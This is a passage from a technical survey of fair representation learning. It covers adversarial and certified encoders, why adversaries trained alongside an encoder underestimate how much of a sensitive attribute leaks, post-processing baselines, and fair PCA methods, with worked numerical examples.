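For both values of Z, A = 0 is more likely, so an adversary that minimises cross-entropy always guesses A = 0. Z then appears to hide A, even though a bank that approves everyone with Z = 1 approves 40 percent of the smaller group and 3 percent of the larger one, a gap of 0.37. The balanced score detects this gap. Madras and colleagues admit this score can be harder to optimise, and they leave open which score works best in practice.

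### Accuracy in the experiments

Edwards and Storkey compared their adversarial encoder with Zemel and colleagues' method on the Adult dataset and on about 100,000 US hospital records of people with diabetes. The hospital task was to predict readmission, and the encoder had to hide whether a patient was white. They trained each method with 100 random settings and scored the results by accuracy minus t times the parity gap, for t from 0 to 3. The adversarial encoder had the higher average score at every t on both datasets. The difference was statistically significant for most values of t on Adult and up to about t = 2 on the hospital records.

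Madras and colleagues varied γ between 0.1 and 4 on Adult and plotted accuracy against each kind of gap. When the gap had to be small, the score designed for that kind of gap gave the most accurate classifiers. Otherwise the results were uneven, which they attributed to unstable training.

Their experiment most relevant to a data producer used health records from more than 60,000 patients. They trained an encoder to satisfy equalized odds between patients older and younger than 70, using a general index of illness as Y. They then froze the encoder and trained ordinary classifiers on its output Z for ten new tasks, each predicting whether a patient had filed an insurance claim for a particular condition. Their representation gave the fairest predictions on seven of the ten tasks. They reported that it reduced the equalized-odds gap by about 20 percent on average compared with a model trained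 directly on the data, although their figures for the individual tasks show an average reduction of about 40 percent. On one task the gap fell from 0.419 to 0.199, and on another only from 0.020 to 0.019. Accuracy was only slightly lower than with the other learned representations.

A separate adversary guessed the age group from this representation with 76.1 percent accuracy, compared with about 74 percent for always guessing the larger group. This small difference is weak evidence that age is hidden, because 76.1 percent accuracy is compatible with a parity gap of anywhere from 0.08 to 0.68 for a user who discriminates on purpose, depending on which group the errors fall in. The encoder was also not meant to hide age completely, since equalized odds allows Z to contain whatever information Y contains about age.

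### A weight is a price

None of these papers gives an upper bound on lost accuracy, largely because of the form of the objective. The weight γ sets how much task loss is worth accepting to remove one unit of leakage, but it does not cap the total task loss.

Suppose two groups are of equal size, the features predict Y perfectly, and the task loss is the error rate, with α = 1 and β = 0. By Kamiran and Calders' formula, each reduction in the parity gap lowers accuracy by half as much. At γ = 0.49, the added error outweighs the benefit of hiding the attribute, so the best encoder keeps Y intact and loses no accuracy. At γ = 0.51, the best encoder removes all the leakage. The error rate then rises by 0.1 if the base rates differ by 0.2, and by 0.3 if they differ by 0.6, so a producer who knows only that γ = 0.51 cannot tell how much accuracy will be lost.

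The effect of a given weight can also depend on the number of records in the table. In Zemel and colleagues' formulas, the reconstruction and task terms are sums over all the people, while the parity term is a difference between averages. Doubling the number of records therefore halves the importance of parity relative to the other two terms, unless the producer changes the weights.

One can derive a limited bound from γ. If training finds the exact minimum of task loss + γ × leakage, the result is at least as good as any other encoder the network could represent. One such encoder outputs an ordinary classifier's yes-or-no answer, and its leakage is that classifier's parity gap. Therefore

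error after hiding ≤ ordinary classifier's error + γ × ordinary classifier's parity gap

For Beutel and colleagues' network on Adult, the last term of the bound is 0.19γ. Always answering "no" would lower that network's accuracy by only about seven points, so the bound is informative only when γ is below about 0.4. Most of the range that Madras and colleagues tried is above that. The bound also requires the training loss to be the error rate, but the classifiers in these experiments were generally trained on cross-entropy.

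### Training may not find the minimum

Even that bound fails if training stops short of the exact minimum. For a convex problem, it is often possible to compute how far a solution is from the best one. These objectives are not convex, so training can settle on a poor encoder with no sign that a better one exists. Edwards and Storkey call it "unrealistic" to expect the adversary to reach a global optimum at each step. They give no formal guarantee that the alternating steps converge, and point instead to good results in many earlier papers. They also found that Zemel and colleagues' method, which has no adversary, often got stuck and needed many attempts. Some of the accuracy lost in an experiment may therefore come from poor training rather than from hiding A.

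A weak adversary causes the opposite error, making the accuracy lost by hiding A look smaller than it is. The adversary that Madras and colleagues trained on Adult had a single hidden layer of eight units. If a larger network could still recover A, the representation leaks more than the experiment suggests, and hiding A properly might reduce accuracy below the reported figure. *Adversarial Learned Fair Representations using Dampening and Stacking* (2022) proposes training against several adversaries of increasing strength. *FARE* cites several papers that found representations learned by adversarial methods are often much less fair than they appear.

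In *Learning to Succeed while Teaching to Fail*, Sokolić, Qiu and colleagues (2017) transformed images of faces so that a company could check whether two pictures showed the same person without learning the person's sex. A linear transformation cut one type of classifier's accuracy at guessing sex from 96.7 to 45.8 percent and left face matching almost unchanged. Their guarantee covers only a declared list of algorithms and data.

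The structure of these networks also gives reason to doubt that they remove A. *10 Years of Fair Representations* (2024) warns that information may survive in a deterministic network whose activation functions map different inputs to different outputs. Such a network can keep the information about A but rearrange it so that a small adversary fails to find it. Adding randomness or rounding Z coarsely can destroy information, and Louizos and colleagues found that using random draws of Z helped with hiding. Better statistical methods do not fully solve the problem of relying on an adversary. In 2025, Luo and colleagues trained an adversary on one part of the data and tested the parity gap on another, so that overfitting would not make the gap look too small. Their proof still assumes the best possible adversary, which they approximate in practice by ordinary training.

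### The task loss covers one task

The task term measures accuracy only on the Y used in training, so an encoder that outputs just its best guess at Y can score well on it and be useless for other tasks. Madras and colleagues warn that without the reconstruction term, the adversary will "stamp out" information irrelevant to the training label. They therefore kept the reconstruction term, with β = 1, for their ten transfer tasks, and got better results with α = 0, which drops the original task loss.

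Reconstruction error gives only indirect protection, because it is an average over columns. Suppose a table has 100 unrelated columns on the same scale, and the encoder preserves 99 of them perfectly and discards the last. The reconstruction error is only 1 percent of the total variance, but a user whose target depends only on the discarded column cannot predict it from the encoding. The good results on ten medical conditions do not rule out a similar loss of accuracy on an eleventh.

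In 2017, Calmon and colleagues replaced the weight with explicit limits on how far records could move. *Censored and Fair Universal Representations using Generative Adversarial Models* (Kairouz, Liao and colleagues, 2019) also set an explicit limit, keeping the adversary but dropping the task labels. The producer knows in advance how far the data may move on average, but still not how much accuracy a particular user will lose.

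## Testing whether the attribute is hidden and what accuracy is left, from 2018

A producer who cannot bound the lost accuracy in advance can still measure it afterwards. Most papers on learned encodings use roughly the same test. Starting in 2018, several groups found that this test often made the sensitive attribute A look better hidden than it was.

### The usual test

1. Train the encoder, freeze it and encode all the records.
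2. Train a new adversary to predict A from Z and, separately, a new classifier to predict Y from Z.
3. On records held back from training, measure how often each is right, and measure the classifier's parity gap.
4. Turn the method's dial, for example the weight γ, and repeat.

Each setting of the trade-off parameter gives one point on a plot of accuracy against the parity gap. Researchers usually draw a line, called the Pareto front, through the points that no other point beats on both measures. If one method's front lies above another's, that method gives more accuracy at the same gap.

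In *iFair*, Lahoti, Gummadi and Weikum (2019) compared their own method, which tries to treat similar people similarly, with Zemel and colleagues' encoder on Adult. Logistic regression on the original data was 84 percent accurate, with a parity gap of 0.19. When they tuned the encoder for utility, accuracy fell to 81 percent and the gap rose to 0.25. When they tuned it to treat similar people alike, the gap fell to 0.01, but accuracy was 76 percent, the same as always answering "no".

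Lahoti and colleagues used only one kind of adversary, a logistic regression, to test how well the encodings hid A. In *Learning Fair Representations through Uniformly Distributed Sensitive Attributes*, Kenfack, Ramírez Rivera and colleagues called logistic regression a weak adversary and added a small neural network to the test. Their encoder trains alongside a separate network that tries to predict randomly flipped values of A. With half the values flipped, that network can do no better than predict a probability of 50% for everyone, whatever Z contains. The objective therefore does not force the encoder to remove A, and the only evidence that A is hidden comes from the test.

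On Adult, the neural network guessed sex with 84.5 percent accuracy from the original features and 68.6 percent from the encoding, about the same as always guessing "male". Accuracy in predicting income fell from 85.6 to 82.8 percent. On German Credit, accuracy in predicting credit risk fell from 78.3 to 70.1 percent, about the same as always guessing "good borrower", so the encoding may have been useless for that task. Kenfack and colleagues say they cannot conclude that their encoder will withstand every future adversary.

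### What the curve leaves open

A trade-off curve shows how much accuracy was lost for a given reduction in the parity gap on one dataset, with one task and one kind of classifier. A producer can use it to reject a poor method, but a buyer with different data or a different task may lose much more accuracy.

Even the curve's fairness values may not hold on new data. *Impossibility results for fair representations* (2021) shows that no one can guarantee a representation is fair without access to the distribution of the data it will be used on. That distribution can differ between universities or from one academic year to the next.

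Researchers also tend to pick the dial settings after seeing the results. Suppose 50 encoders all allow exactly 80 percent accuracy, and their errors on a test set of 1,000 people are independent. The luckiest will score about 83 percent. A front drawn through the best points on the test set consists largely of lucky results like this. Choosing the settings on separate validation records avoids the problem. Lahoti and colleagues did so, but they also reported the best of three runs for each setting.

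The plotted parity gap is usually measured on a classifier trained only for accuracy, but an adversarial user can train a classifier on the same encoding that has a much larger gap.

### A fresh adversary finds what the old one missed

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, tested whether an adversary's failure to predict the sensitive attribute A during training means that A is gone. They used about 160,000 tweets for each experiment. An encoder turned each tweet into a list of numbers, from which a classifier predicted whether the tweet was positive or whether it mentioned another user. The adversary was trained to predict the writer's race, gender or age. The data were balanced, so chance accuracy was 50 percent for every attribute and both tasks.

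By the end of training, the adversaries' accuracy was within about four percentage points of chance. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and trained an attacker with the same architecture on the same tweets.

| Task | Hidden attribute | Attacker's accuracy without / with adversarial training | Task accuracy without / with adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5 / 56.0 | 67.4 / 64.7 |
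| Mention | Race | 71.5 / 63.1 | 81.2 / 81.5 |
| Mention | Gender | 60.1 / 58.5 | 77.5 / 75.6 |
| Mention | Age | 59.4 / 57.3 | 74.7 / 72.5 |

Adversarial training removed some of the information about A, but for gender it removed very little and still lowered task accuracy by about two points. On the mention task with race, the training adversary's result suggested that no user could produce a parity gap above about 0.08, but the fresh attacker's guesses, used as decisions, have a gap of about 0.26.

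The difference probably arises because the training adversary must adapt to an encoder that changes at every step, while the attacker is trained on a fixed one. Elazar and Goldberg ruled out the explanation that the encoder had learned to remove the attributes only from its training tweets. Attackers trained on 90 percent of those tweets still recovered the attributes from the other 10 percent, with accuracies between 58.1 and 64.3 percent.

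They also tried to strengthen the training adversary by making it up to 27 times wider, giving it up to five times the weight, and using several adversaries at once. Five adversaries lowered the attacker's accuracy on race in the sentiment task from 56.0 to 54.8 percent, but no setting worked best in every case or removed the leak completely. With a weight of five, the sentiment classifier's accuracy fell to chance, and with ten adversaries the classifier could not be trained.

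The race labels came from a model that used the tweets' wording and location, so race was unusually easy to detect in this dataset. But the leak also appeared for gender and age, which people had labelled by hand.

*Fair Normalizing Flows* (Balunović, Ruoss and Vechev, 2021) found larger leaks in three adversarial methods on Adult. An adversary with one layer of eight units guessed sex from Madras and colleagues' encoding with 72.1 percent accuracy, and one with three layers of 200 units reached 84.6 percent. For MaxEnt-ARL, an adversary's accuracy rose from 50.0 to 85.2 percent after simple preprocessing of the encoding. Cornacchia and colleagues' classifiers guessed sex about as accurately from the ordinary Adult columns with sex and marital status removed.

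Accuracy on income was about 86 percent with the three encoders, so hiding sex seemed to barely reduce accuracy, but at least two of the encoders had hidden very little information about sex.

Balunović and colleagues also built an example in which the group can be hidden perfectly with almost no loss of accuracy. Each person has two numbers. The second is around 3 in one group and around −3 in the other, and Y is 1 when the two numbers have the same sign. Reversing both signs for everyone in the second group makes the groups identical, and the sign of the first number then predicts Y almost perfectly. They ran adversarial training on this example 100 times, and it rarely found an encoding that hid the group.

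Later tests automated the search for a strong adversary. *10 Years of Fair Representations* describes an experiment that ran 110,000 of these searches across eight methods and six datasets. In each search, software chose the type of adversary, its settings and the preprocessing. The results supported the paper's warning about encoders without randomness or rounding. An automated search is less likely to miss a leak, but it covers only the models that the software tries.

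### Computing the best adversary

Balunović and colleagues' own encoder makes the search unnecessary. The best adversary guesses, for each value of Z, the group in which that value is more common. An ordinary neural network may map many different people to the same value of Z, so nobody can compute how common each value is. Balunović and colleagues use a separate reversible encoder for each group, which lets them trace each value of Z back to one original record per group and look up how common that record was.

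For categorical data, the best such encoding can be found without a neural network. Suppose three types of record make up 50, 30 and 20 percent of the men, and 20, 50 and 30 percent of the women. The producer gives one code to the most common type in each group, a second code to the next most common, and a third to the least common. Each code is then equally common among men and women, so it gives no information about sex.

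This pairing ignores Y, so it can give the same code to men who repay their loans and women who do not. Balunović and colleagues therefore also made a version that pairs only records with the same predicted label, and a parameter sets how often the encoder uses each version. On Adult, a classifier using their encoding predicted income with 84.4 percent accuracy, and they calculated that no adversary could guess sex with more than 61.1 percent accuracy. The adversary they trained reached 59.6 percent.

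Under the inequality relating hiding to fairness, a limit of 61.1 percent allows a parity gap of up to 0.22, slightly more than the 0.19 gap of Zhao and Gordon's ordinary income predictor. The limit is still useful because it also applies to a user who discriminates on purpose.

The calculation uses the producer's estimates of how common each record is in each group. If the estimates for both groups are close enough to the truth, the real limit on the gap is at most ε higher than the calculated one. Balunović and colleagues prove this but say that computing ε is often impractical. In their experiments, the limits held for the adversaries they tried.

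### Counting people in a finite number of cells

*FARE* removes the need for such estimates by restricting what the encoder can output. The encoder is a decision tree that sorts people into k cells, and everyone in a cell gets the same Z. A user can then no longer treat two people in one cell differently, except at random. Here is an example with three cells:

| Cell | Share of all men | Share of all women | Best adversary's guess |
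|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | man |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | either |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | woman |

The most discriminatory rule approves cell 1 and rejects cell 3, and its parity gap is 0.10 whatever it does with cell 2. No neural network of any size can have a larger gap using Z, because Z contains only the cell. If an encoder's outputs were nearly all different, nearly every value would appear only once in the sample, so the gap could not be estimated by counting.

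The producer has only a sample, so the certificate must allow for chance. If 50 of 100 people in a cell are women, the true share could plausibly be from 40 to 60 percent. With 5,000 women among 10,000 people, the range is 49 to 51 percent. The method computes such a range for each cell, using records not used to build the tree, and takes the worst case. It also allows for sampling error in the two groups' overall sizes and in the number of people per cell. The resulting limit on the parity gap holds with 95 percent confidence for every downstream classifier, whatever the shape of the data. This requires new people to come from the same population as the sample.

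More cells preserve more detail about each person, but each cell then contains fewer people and the certificate gets looser. To build the tree, the algorithm chooses splits that minimise

(1 − γ) × impurity of Y + γ × (½ − impurity of A)

where impurity is 2p(1 − p) and p is the share of people in a cell with the value 1. A good cell therefore contains people with mostly the same outcome but a balanced mix of groups.

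On the Heritage Health data, with age as A, one encoding allowed 79.3 percent accuracy. The classifier used in the main test had a parity gap of 0.262, and the certified limit was 0.391. The researchers then trained 24 other classifiers on the same encoding, half for accuracy and half to discriminate as much as possible. Some of those trained for accuracy had larger gaps than the original classifier, but all 24 stayed below 0.391.

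The certificate does not limit how much accuracy is lost. In the main experiments, the most accurate encodings came within 1.5 percentage points of the original data, but results varied more on new tasks. The researchers trained classifiers on encodings of the Health data to predict five other medical conditions, and kept the most accurate with a measured gap of at most 0.20. These were between 0.5 and 5.6 points less accurate than the best of three methods without certificates. The certified limits for the same encodings ranged from 0.48 to 0.73, far above the measured gaps.

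With finitely many cells, a producer who has Y could also count the outcomes in each cell. The best rule for predicting Y assigns each cell its more common outcome, so its error is the share of all people whose outcome is the less common one in their cell. An upper confidence limit on that error is also an upper limit on degradation, because the error on the original data cannot be below zero. This would work only for a target for which the producer has labels, and a bank with another target would need a new count.

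### Adjusting the decisions instead

Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, compared encoders with post-processing, a much simpler remedy. A user trains the most accurate model available, which gives each person a score, and then sets a separate cutoff for each group. For equalized odds, the user picks the most accurate cutoffs that keep the equalized-odds gap within a chosen limit.

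Earlier comparisons had often put post-processing at a disadvantage. Researchers usually required it to equalise the rates exactly, while other methods could leave a small gap and keep more accuracy. The methods also often started from different models, so an apparent advantage in fairness could come from a better underlying model.

To compare models when neither is both fairer and more accurate, Cruz and Hardt took a model trained to be fair and reset its cutoffs for the highest accuracy, ignoring fairness, which they call unprocessing. Suppose a fair model is 78 percent accurate with a gap of 0.02, and an ordinary model is 80 percent accurate with a gap of 0.15. If the fair model reaches only 79 percent after unprocessing, the ordinary model probably has the better scores, and it should be at least as accurate as the fair model once its cutoffs are adjusted to a gap of 0.02.

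They trained 11,000 models on six datasets. The main experiments used five tasks from the American Community Survey, each with 0.6 to 2.3 million records and four racial groups. For each dataset, they trained 50 versions of each of 20 methods, chose the model with the most accurate unprocessed predictions on validation data, and adjusted its cutoffs. On separate test data, the adjusted model matched or beat all 1,000 models at every size of gap.

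Zemel and colleagues' encoder reached small gaps but lost a lot of accuracy. Correlation Remover, a linear method, also gave poor trade-offs between fairness and accuracy. Both were at some disadvantage because Cruz and Hardt measured equalized odds, which neither method is designed to achieve directly.

In 2016, Hardt and others proved that if a model's scores are close to the best possible in squared error, adjusting its cutoffs is close to the best way to achieve equalized odds. Cruz and Hardt think modern methods come this close on ordinary tabular data, which would explain their findings. They did not test images or text.

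Post-processing hides nothing, and it works only if the bank knows each applicant's group and cooperates. *10 Years of Fair Representations* therefore treats hiding A from later users as the main remaining reason to learn a fair representation. Cruz and Hardt's curves are still a useful benchmark for a producer, because they show how much accuracy a cooperative user could have kept at the same gap. Any accuracy lost beyond that is what the producer gives up to avoid having to trust the user.

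### The same encoding under three models

A comparison in *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* shows that the choice of downstream model can reverse a method's ranking. A tabular foundation model is a neural network pretrained on many tables. Given the labelled rows of a new table, it predicts the labels of other rows without further training. The paper's version, FairTFM, is also trained against an adversary, with a randomly chosen column as A each time. A user can therefore name sex as the sensitive attribute for one table and age for the next. The user can also take the network's internal numbers for each person as an encoding.

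The researchers compared this encoding, FairTFM, with Correlation Remover, Zemel and colleagues' encoder and the unaltered features. They used income data from Alabama, with sex, race and age as sensitive attributes, and trained logistic regression, random forests and XGBoost on each version of the data. When sex was the sensitive attribute and the model was XGBoost, FairTFM gave better trade-offs than Zemel and colleagues' encoder. Correlation Remover had done best with logistic regression, but it made XGBoost's predictions much less fair than the unaltered data did.

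Correlation Remover's method suggests why. Suppose a table has equal numbers of men and women, and men work 5.5 hours a week more on average. The tool subtracts 2.75 from every man's hours and adds 2.75 to every woman's, so the averages match. But a man who worked 40 hours now has 37.25, and a woman who worked 40 hours has 42.75. If the original hours were whole numbers, the decimals reveal everyone's sex. A model built from decision trees can use this pattern, although a linear model cannot.

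The researchers also trained adversaries on FairTFM's encoding and scored them by how well the adversaries ranked members of one group above members of the other, where 0.5 is chance. The average score fell from 0.783 on the original features to 0.542 at the strongest fairness setting. The paper also reports that the score for predicting income fell only from 0.834 to 0.805, but this result is for a different encoding, made with a much weaker fairness setting.

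The paper describes the adversary as linear in one place and as XGBoost in another. Judging by the dataset sizes it gives, each adversary was trained on fewer than 2,000 records. A stronger adversary, or one with more data, might recover more of A.

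## Two kinds of fair PCA and the 2018 complaint about missing guarantees

Neural encoders are hard to analyse because training may stop at a poor solution, and nobody can compute the best adversary for an ordinary network. Principal component analysis (PCA) is a simpler encoder whose best solution comes from a formula, so one can calculate how much a fairness requirement degrades the encoding. In 2018 two teams proposed a "fair PCA" with different aims. Olfat and Aswani (2018), in *Convex Formulations for Fair Principal Component Analysis*, wanted to hide which group each person belongs to, while Samadi and colleagues wanted to describe both groups equally well, without hiding group membership.

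### Principal component analysis

PCA condenses a table with many numerical columns into a few new ones. Suppose each person has n features, and every column averages zero. PCA picks k perpendicular directions in the space of features and records only each person's position along them. If the columns of a matrix U are these directions, each of length one, the representation is Z = Uᵀx, and UUᵀx is the best linear reconstruction of the person from it. The reconstruction error is

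error = average of ‖x − UUᵀx‖²

By Pythagoras' theorem, this equals the total variance of the data minus the variance that the k directions capture.

PCA finds the best directions from the covariance matrix Σ, which lists how each pair of columns varies together. Its eigenvectors are n perpendicular directions along which people's positions are uncorrelated, and the eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … ≥ λₙ are the variances along them. PCA keeps the first k eigenvectors, which capture a variance of λ₁ + … + λₖ, the most that any k directions can capture. With eigenvalues 5, 3, 1 and 0.5 and k = 2, it captures 8 of the total 9.5, and the error is 1.5.

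PCA uses neither A nor Y. Researchers often run it before they have a task in mind, to plot data, cluster people or reduce the number of features before training. *Hidden Convexity of Fair PCA and Fast Solver via Eigenvalue Optimization* (Shen, Davis and colleagues, 2025) divides fair versions of PCA into those that make the groups' projected data similar and those that make their reconstruction losses similar.

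### Hiding the group from a family of classifiers

Olfat and Aswani begin with a family F of classifiers that might try to guess A from Z. Each classifier h has an adjustable cutoff t. They define

Δ(h) = largest value, over all t, of | P(h guesses 1 | A = 1) − P(h guesses 1 | A = 0) |

and Δ(F) as an upper limit on Δ(h) for every h in the family. The smallest such limit is one minus twice the balanced error of the family's best adversary, so it bounds the parity gap of any decision rule in F, though not of rules outside the family.

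They also bound the sampling error. With n test records, the true Δ(F) exceeds the measured one by at most 8√(V/n) + δ, with probability at least 1 − exp(−nδ²/2). V measures how flexible the family of classifiers is, and equals k + 1 for linear classifiers on k components. With five components and 15,000 test records, about 30 percent of Adult, the margin at 95 percent confidence is 0.16 + 0.02 = 0.18, so if the measured Δ(F) is 0.07, the true one is at most 0.25. With 300 records, 30 percent of German Credit, the margin exceeds 1 and the bound is useless.

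To make Δ small, Olfat and Aswani reason about bell curves. If each group's data follow a Gaussian distribution, so do the projected data, and a Gaussian is fully described by its means and covariances. A projection that makes both equal across the groups therefore hides A completely. With f for the difference between the two group means, and Σ₁ and Σ₀ for the groups' covariance matrices, they want both of these to be small:

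‖Uᵀf‖ and ‖Uᵀ(Σ₁ − Σ₀)U‖

Searching over U directly is a non-convex problem, so they search over the matrix P = UUᵀ instead. A true projection matrix has k eigenvalues equal to 1 and the rest equal to 0. They let the eigenvalues take any values between 0 and 1 that add up to at most k. This makes the search a semidefinite program, a kind of convex problem for which solvers reliably find the global optimum. The program maximises captured variance, with a hard limit δ on the difference in means and a penalty, weighted by μ, on the difference in covariances. They then take the k leading eigenvectors of P.

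They tested the method with five components on 15 datasets. Each cell below lists, in order, the share of variance captured, the measured Δ for linear support vector machines (a standard classifier), and the measured Δ for a nonlinear version with a Gaussian kernel.

| Dataset | Ordinary PCA | Limit on means | Limits on means and covariances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 11.4% / 0.54 / 0.54 | 9.3% / 0.14 / 0.35 | 5.3% / 0.07 / 0.15 |
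| German Credit | 11.2% / 0.21 / 0.31 | 10.9% / 0.14 / 0.33 | 8.8% / 0.11 / 0.29 |
| Recidivism | 56.3% / 0.24 / 0.26 | 46.6% / 0.08 / 0.16 | 39.3% / 0.08 / 0.21 |
| Wine Quality | 50.2% / 0.97 / 0.96 | 37.3% / 0.21 / 0.51 | 10.1% / 0.06 / 0.13 |

Matching the means provided most of the protection against linear adversaries. The covariance limit helped more against nonlinear adversaries on Adult and Wine Quality, but it greatly reduced the captured variance. On Recidivism, it also reduced the captured variance and made the nonlinear gap worse.

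One use of fair PCA needs no classifier. Olfat and Aswani clustered about 6,000 women by their daily activity, as an insurer might to set rates. After ordinary PCA, women over 40 made up 43, 33 and 9 percent of the three clusters, so prices set by cluster would differ by age. With both limits, the shares were 36, 36 and 37 percent.

### Equal means and covariances can still leak

The argument about bell curves fails when the data are not Gaussian. Suppose one group's positions along a component follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, while half of the other group sits at −1 and half at +1. The means and variances match, but a bank using a linear rule that approves everyone above 0.9 still approves half of the second group and 18 percent of the first.

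Lee, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Fast and Efficient MMD-based Fair PCA via Optimization over Stiefel Manifold*, built a three-dimensional dataset of this kind, on which Olfat and Aswani's method left the groups visibly different. Their method uses the maximum mean discrepancy, the measure that Louizos and colleagues had added to their autoencoder, to compare the groups' whole projected distributions. The resulting optimization problem is non-convex, so their theorems guarantee only a local optimum.

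They also criticised the last step of the semidefinite program. Olfat and Aswani prove that extracting k eigenvectors from P loses nothing when there are no fairness limits. With limits, P can spread its weight over more than k directions, so the extraction discards some of the captured variance. On German Credit with ten components, ordinary PCA captured 38.3 percent of the variance, Olfat and Aswani's method 29.8 percent, and Lee and colleagues' method 34.1 percent. The two fair methods had the same measured discrepancy, so some of the loss that appeared to come from hiding the attribute was due to the algorithm.

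### Sharing the reconstruction loss

Samadi and colleagues started with photographs of faces from the Labeled Faces in the Wild dataset, which they prepared as images of 42 by 42 pixels, or 1,764 numbers each. After PCA, the average reconstruction error was higher for women than for men, by up to 10 percent of the total error at 20 components. They then drew 20 samples of 1,000 faces, with men and women equally likely, and averaged the results. The error was still higher for women, so a shortage of women in the data cannot be the whole explanation.

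Raw error can mislead, though. A group whose faces vary more will have a larger error under almost any projection. Samadi and colleagues therefore compare each group with the best that k directions could do for that group alone:

extra loss of a group = its error under U − its error under its own best k directions

They define fair PCA as the projection that minimizes the larger of the two groups' average extra losses. Giving each group its own projection would reduce both extra losses to zero, but they rule that out because using different models for different groups raises legal and ethical concerns.

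Suppose two groups of equal size have two uncorrelated features, and PCA keeps one component. The features have variances 5 and 2 in group 0, and 1 and 3 in group 1.

| Direction kept | Error, group 0 | Extra loss, group 0 | Error, group 1 | Extra loss, group 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First feature (ordinary PCA) | 2.0 | 0 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Fair direction | 3.2 | 1.2 | 2.2 | 1.2 |

The fair direction gives the first feature a squared weight of 0.6 and the second 0.4. It lowers group 1's loss by 0.8, raises group 0's by 1.2, and increases the average error from 2.5 to 2.7. Samadi and colleagues saw the same kind of trade-off in the face data, where the common loss was roughly midway between the men's and women's losses under ordinary PCA.

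One could aim for equal raw errors instead. Vu, Tran and colleagues (2022) point out in *Distributionally Robust Fair Principal Components via Geodesic Descents* that this is sometimes impossible. It is impossible, for example, when one group varies more than the other in every direction. They state that equal errors are possible only if the difference between the groups' second-moment matrices has rank at most k. That condition is too strict. In the example, the difference has rank 2 and k is 1, yet squared weights of 0.8 and 0.2 give both groups an error of 2.6.

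Samadi and colleagues prove that with two groups, the extra losses at the optimum are always equal. Shen and colleagues give a shorter proof. Suppose group 0 had the larger extra loss at the optimum. Small changes to the projection would then affect the objective only through group 0, so the projection would be a local optimum for group 0 alone. But in PCA on a single group, every local optimum is global, so group 0's extra loss would be zero and group 1's would be negative, which is impossible.

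The paper's subtitle, "One Extra Dimension", comes from its second theorem. Samadi and colleagues relax the problem to a semidefinite program, much as Olfat and Aswani do, and then solve a linear program that leaves at most two eigenvalues strictly between 0 and 1. The output has k or k + 1 dimensions, and its worst loss is no larger than the best k-dimensional projection's. With G groups, the method needs up to G − 1 extra dimensions, and the losses may not be equal.

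The additional dimension is unnecessary for two groups. Shen and colleagues plot every projection as a point whose two coordinates are the groups' losses. When there are more than two features, these points fill a convex region. The blends of projections that the relaxation allows therefore produce no new points, and some ordinary k-dimensional projection reaches the same optimum. Their solver finds it up to eight times faster than the semidefinite method and takes at most 86 percent longer than plain PCA.

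Xu, Yang and Wood (2026), in *Fairness-Regularized Principal Component Analysis*, add the worst group's extra loss as a penalty to the whole population's total error. They prove that, under a condition on the groups' covariances, a small penalty weight reduces the worst loss in proportion to the weight but raises the total error only in proportion to its square, so the first small gain in fairness adds little error. When the condition fails, a small weight has no effect. This happens in the two-feature example, where the best direction is still the first feature for any weight below 0.25 and switches to the fair direction above 0.25.

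None of this hides A. In the example, group 0 has variance 3.8 along the fair direction and group 1 has 1.8. If both follow bell curves, a user who approves everyone more than 1.6 from zero approves 41 percent of group 0 and 23 percent of group 1. Lee and colleagues (2021) stress that equalising reconstruction losses does not guarantee that later tasks are fair.

### "Most of these works"

Samadi and colleagues made their remark about missing guarantees in a survey of related work. They cite twelve papers from 2008 to 2016 for techniques that directly obfuscate a sensitive attribute. They say their own paper differs because they do not try to hide the attribute, and because "most of these works do not give formal guarantees" limiting how much the transformations can harm the user's objective.

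The twelve papers include those by Kamiran and Calders and by Feldman and colleagues. A separate list contains the encoders of Zemel, Beutel and Madras and their colleagues, the 2017 method of Calmon and others, and Olfat and Aswani's paper. The remark does not cover this second list, although readers could easily take the remark as a judgment on the whole field.

The remark is correct for Kamiran and Calders' paper and for Feldman and colleagues', since neither caps the lost accuracy.

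The word "most" is also needed, because one of the twelve papers does set a formal limit on degradation. In 2015 Zafar and others offered a version of their method in which the user sets how far the training loss may rise, say by 5 percent, and the algorithm finds the fairest classifier within that limit. The limit applies only to the training data, and it comes from constraining a classifier, not from transforming data. Several others among the twelve also modify a learning algorithm, such as a decision tree or naive Bayes, so the word "transformations" fits them poorly.

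The remark would also have been true of the three learned encoders, none of which came with an upper bound on lost accuracy. It is harder to say whether it applies to Calmon and others' method, which limits how far each record may move on average. When Olfat and Aswani tested that method with a tight limit on the Adult dataset, a linear classifier trained on the result scored 0.51 at ranking positive cases above negative ones, where 0.5 is chance. They had to reduce the data to three features with eight bins each to make the method run, so the coarse bins may partly explain the low score, but the limit on distortion did not preserve the classifier's ability to predict. McNamara and colleagues had already proved a bound on prediction loss in 2017, under an additional assumption, in a paper that Samadi and colleagues do not cite.

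They offer a theorem about reconstruction in place of the missing guarantees. No k-dimensional projection has a smaller worst-group loss than theirs, but that loss may still be large, and a producer learns its size only by running the algorithm. The theorem also does not extend to any later prediction. PCA keeps the directions with the most variance, which need not be the ones that matter for predicting Y.

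Olfat and Aswani's experiments show how large that effect can be. On Adult, most of the drop in ranking score came from PCA itself. A fair classifier trained on all the original features scored 0.86, while a linear classifier trained on five ordinary principal components, with no fairness constraint, scored 0.66. The score was 0.69 with the limit on means and 0.57 with both limits.

### Remove one direction, then run PCA

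Hiding the group from linear models does not require a semidefinite program. Kleindessner, Donini and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient fair PCA for fair representation learning*, ask for a projection in which every linear function of Z is uncorrelated with A. A short calculation reduces this to Uᵀf = 0, which means that the two groups have the same average in Z. The solution takes three steps:

1. Compute f, the difference between the two groups' average records.
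2. Subtract from each person's record its component along f, which leaves x − (fᵀx / ‖f‖²) f.
3. Run ordinary PCA on the result and keep k components.

Olfat and Aswani's program has the same solution with δ = 0 and no covariance penalty, because a positive semidefinite P with fᵀPf = 0 must map f to zero. The closed form is much faster to compute. In an experiment with 100 features, the semidefinite program with both limits ran for more than 2,000 seconds. Kleindessner and colleagues' methods took less than half a second with 800 features.

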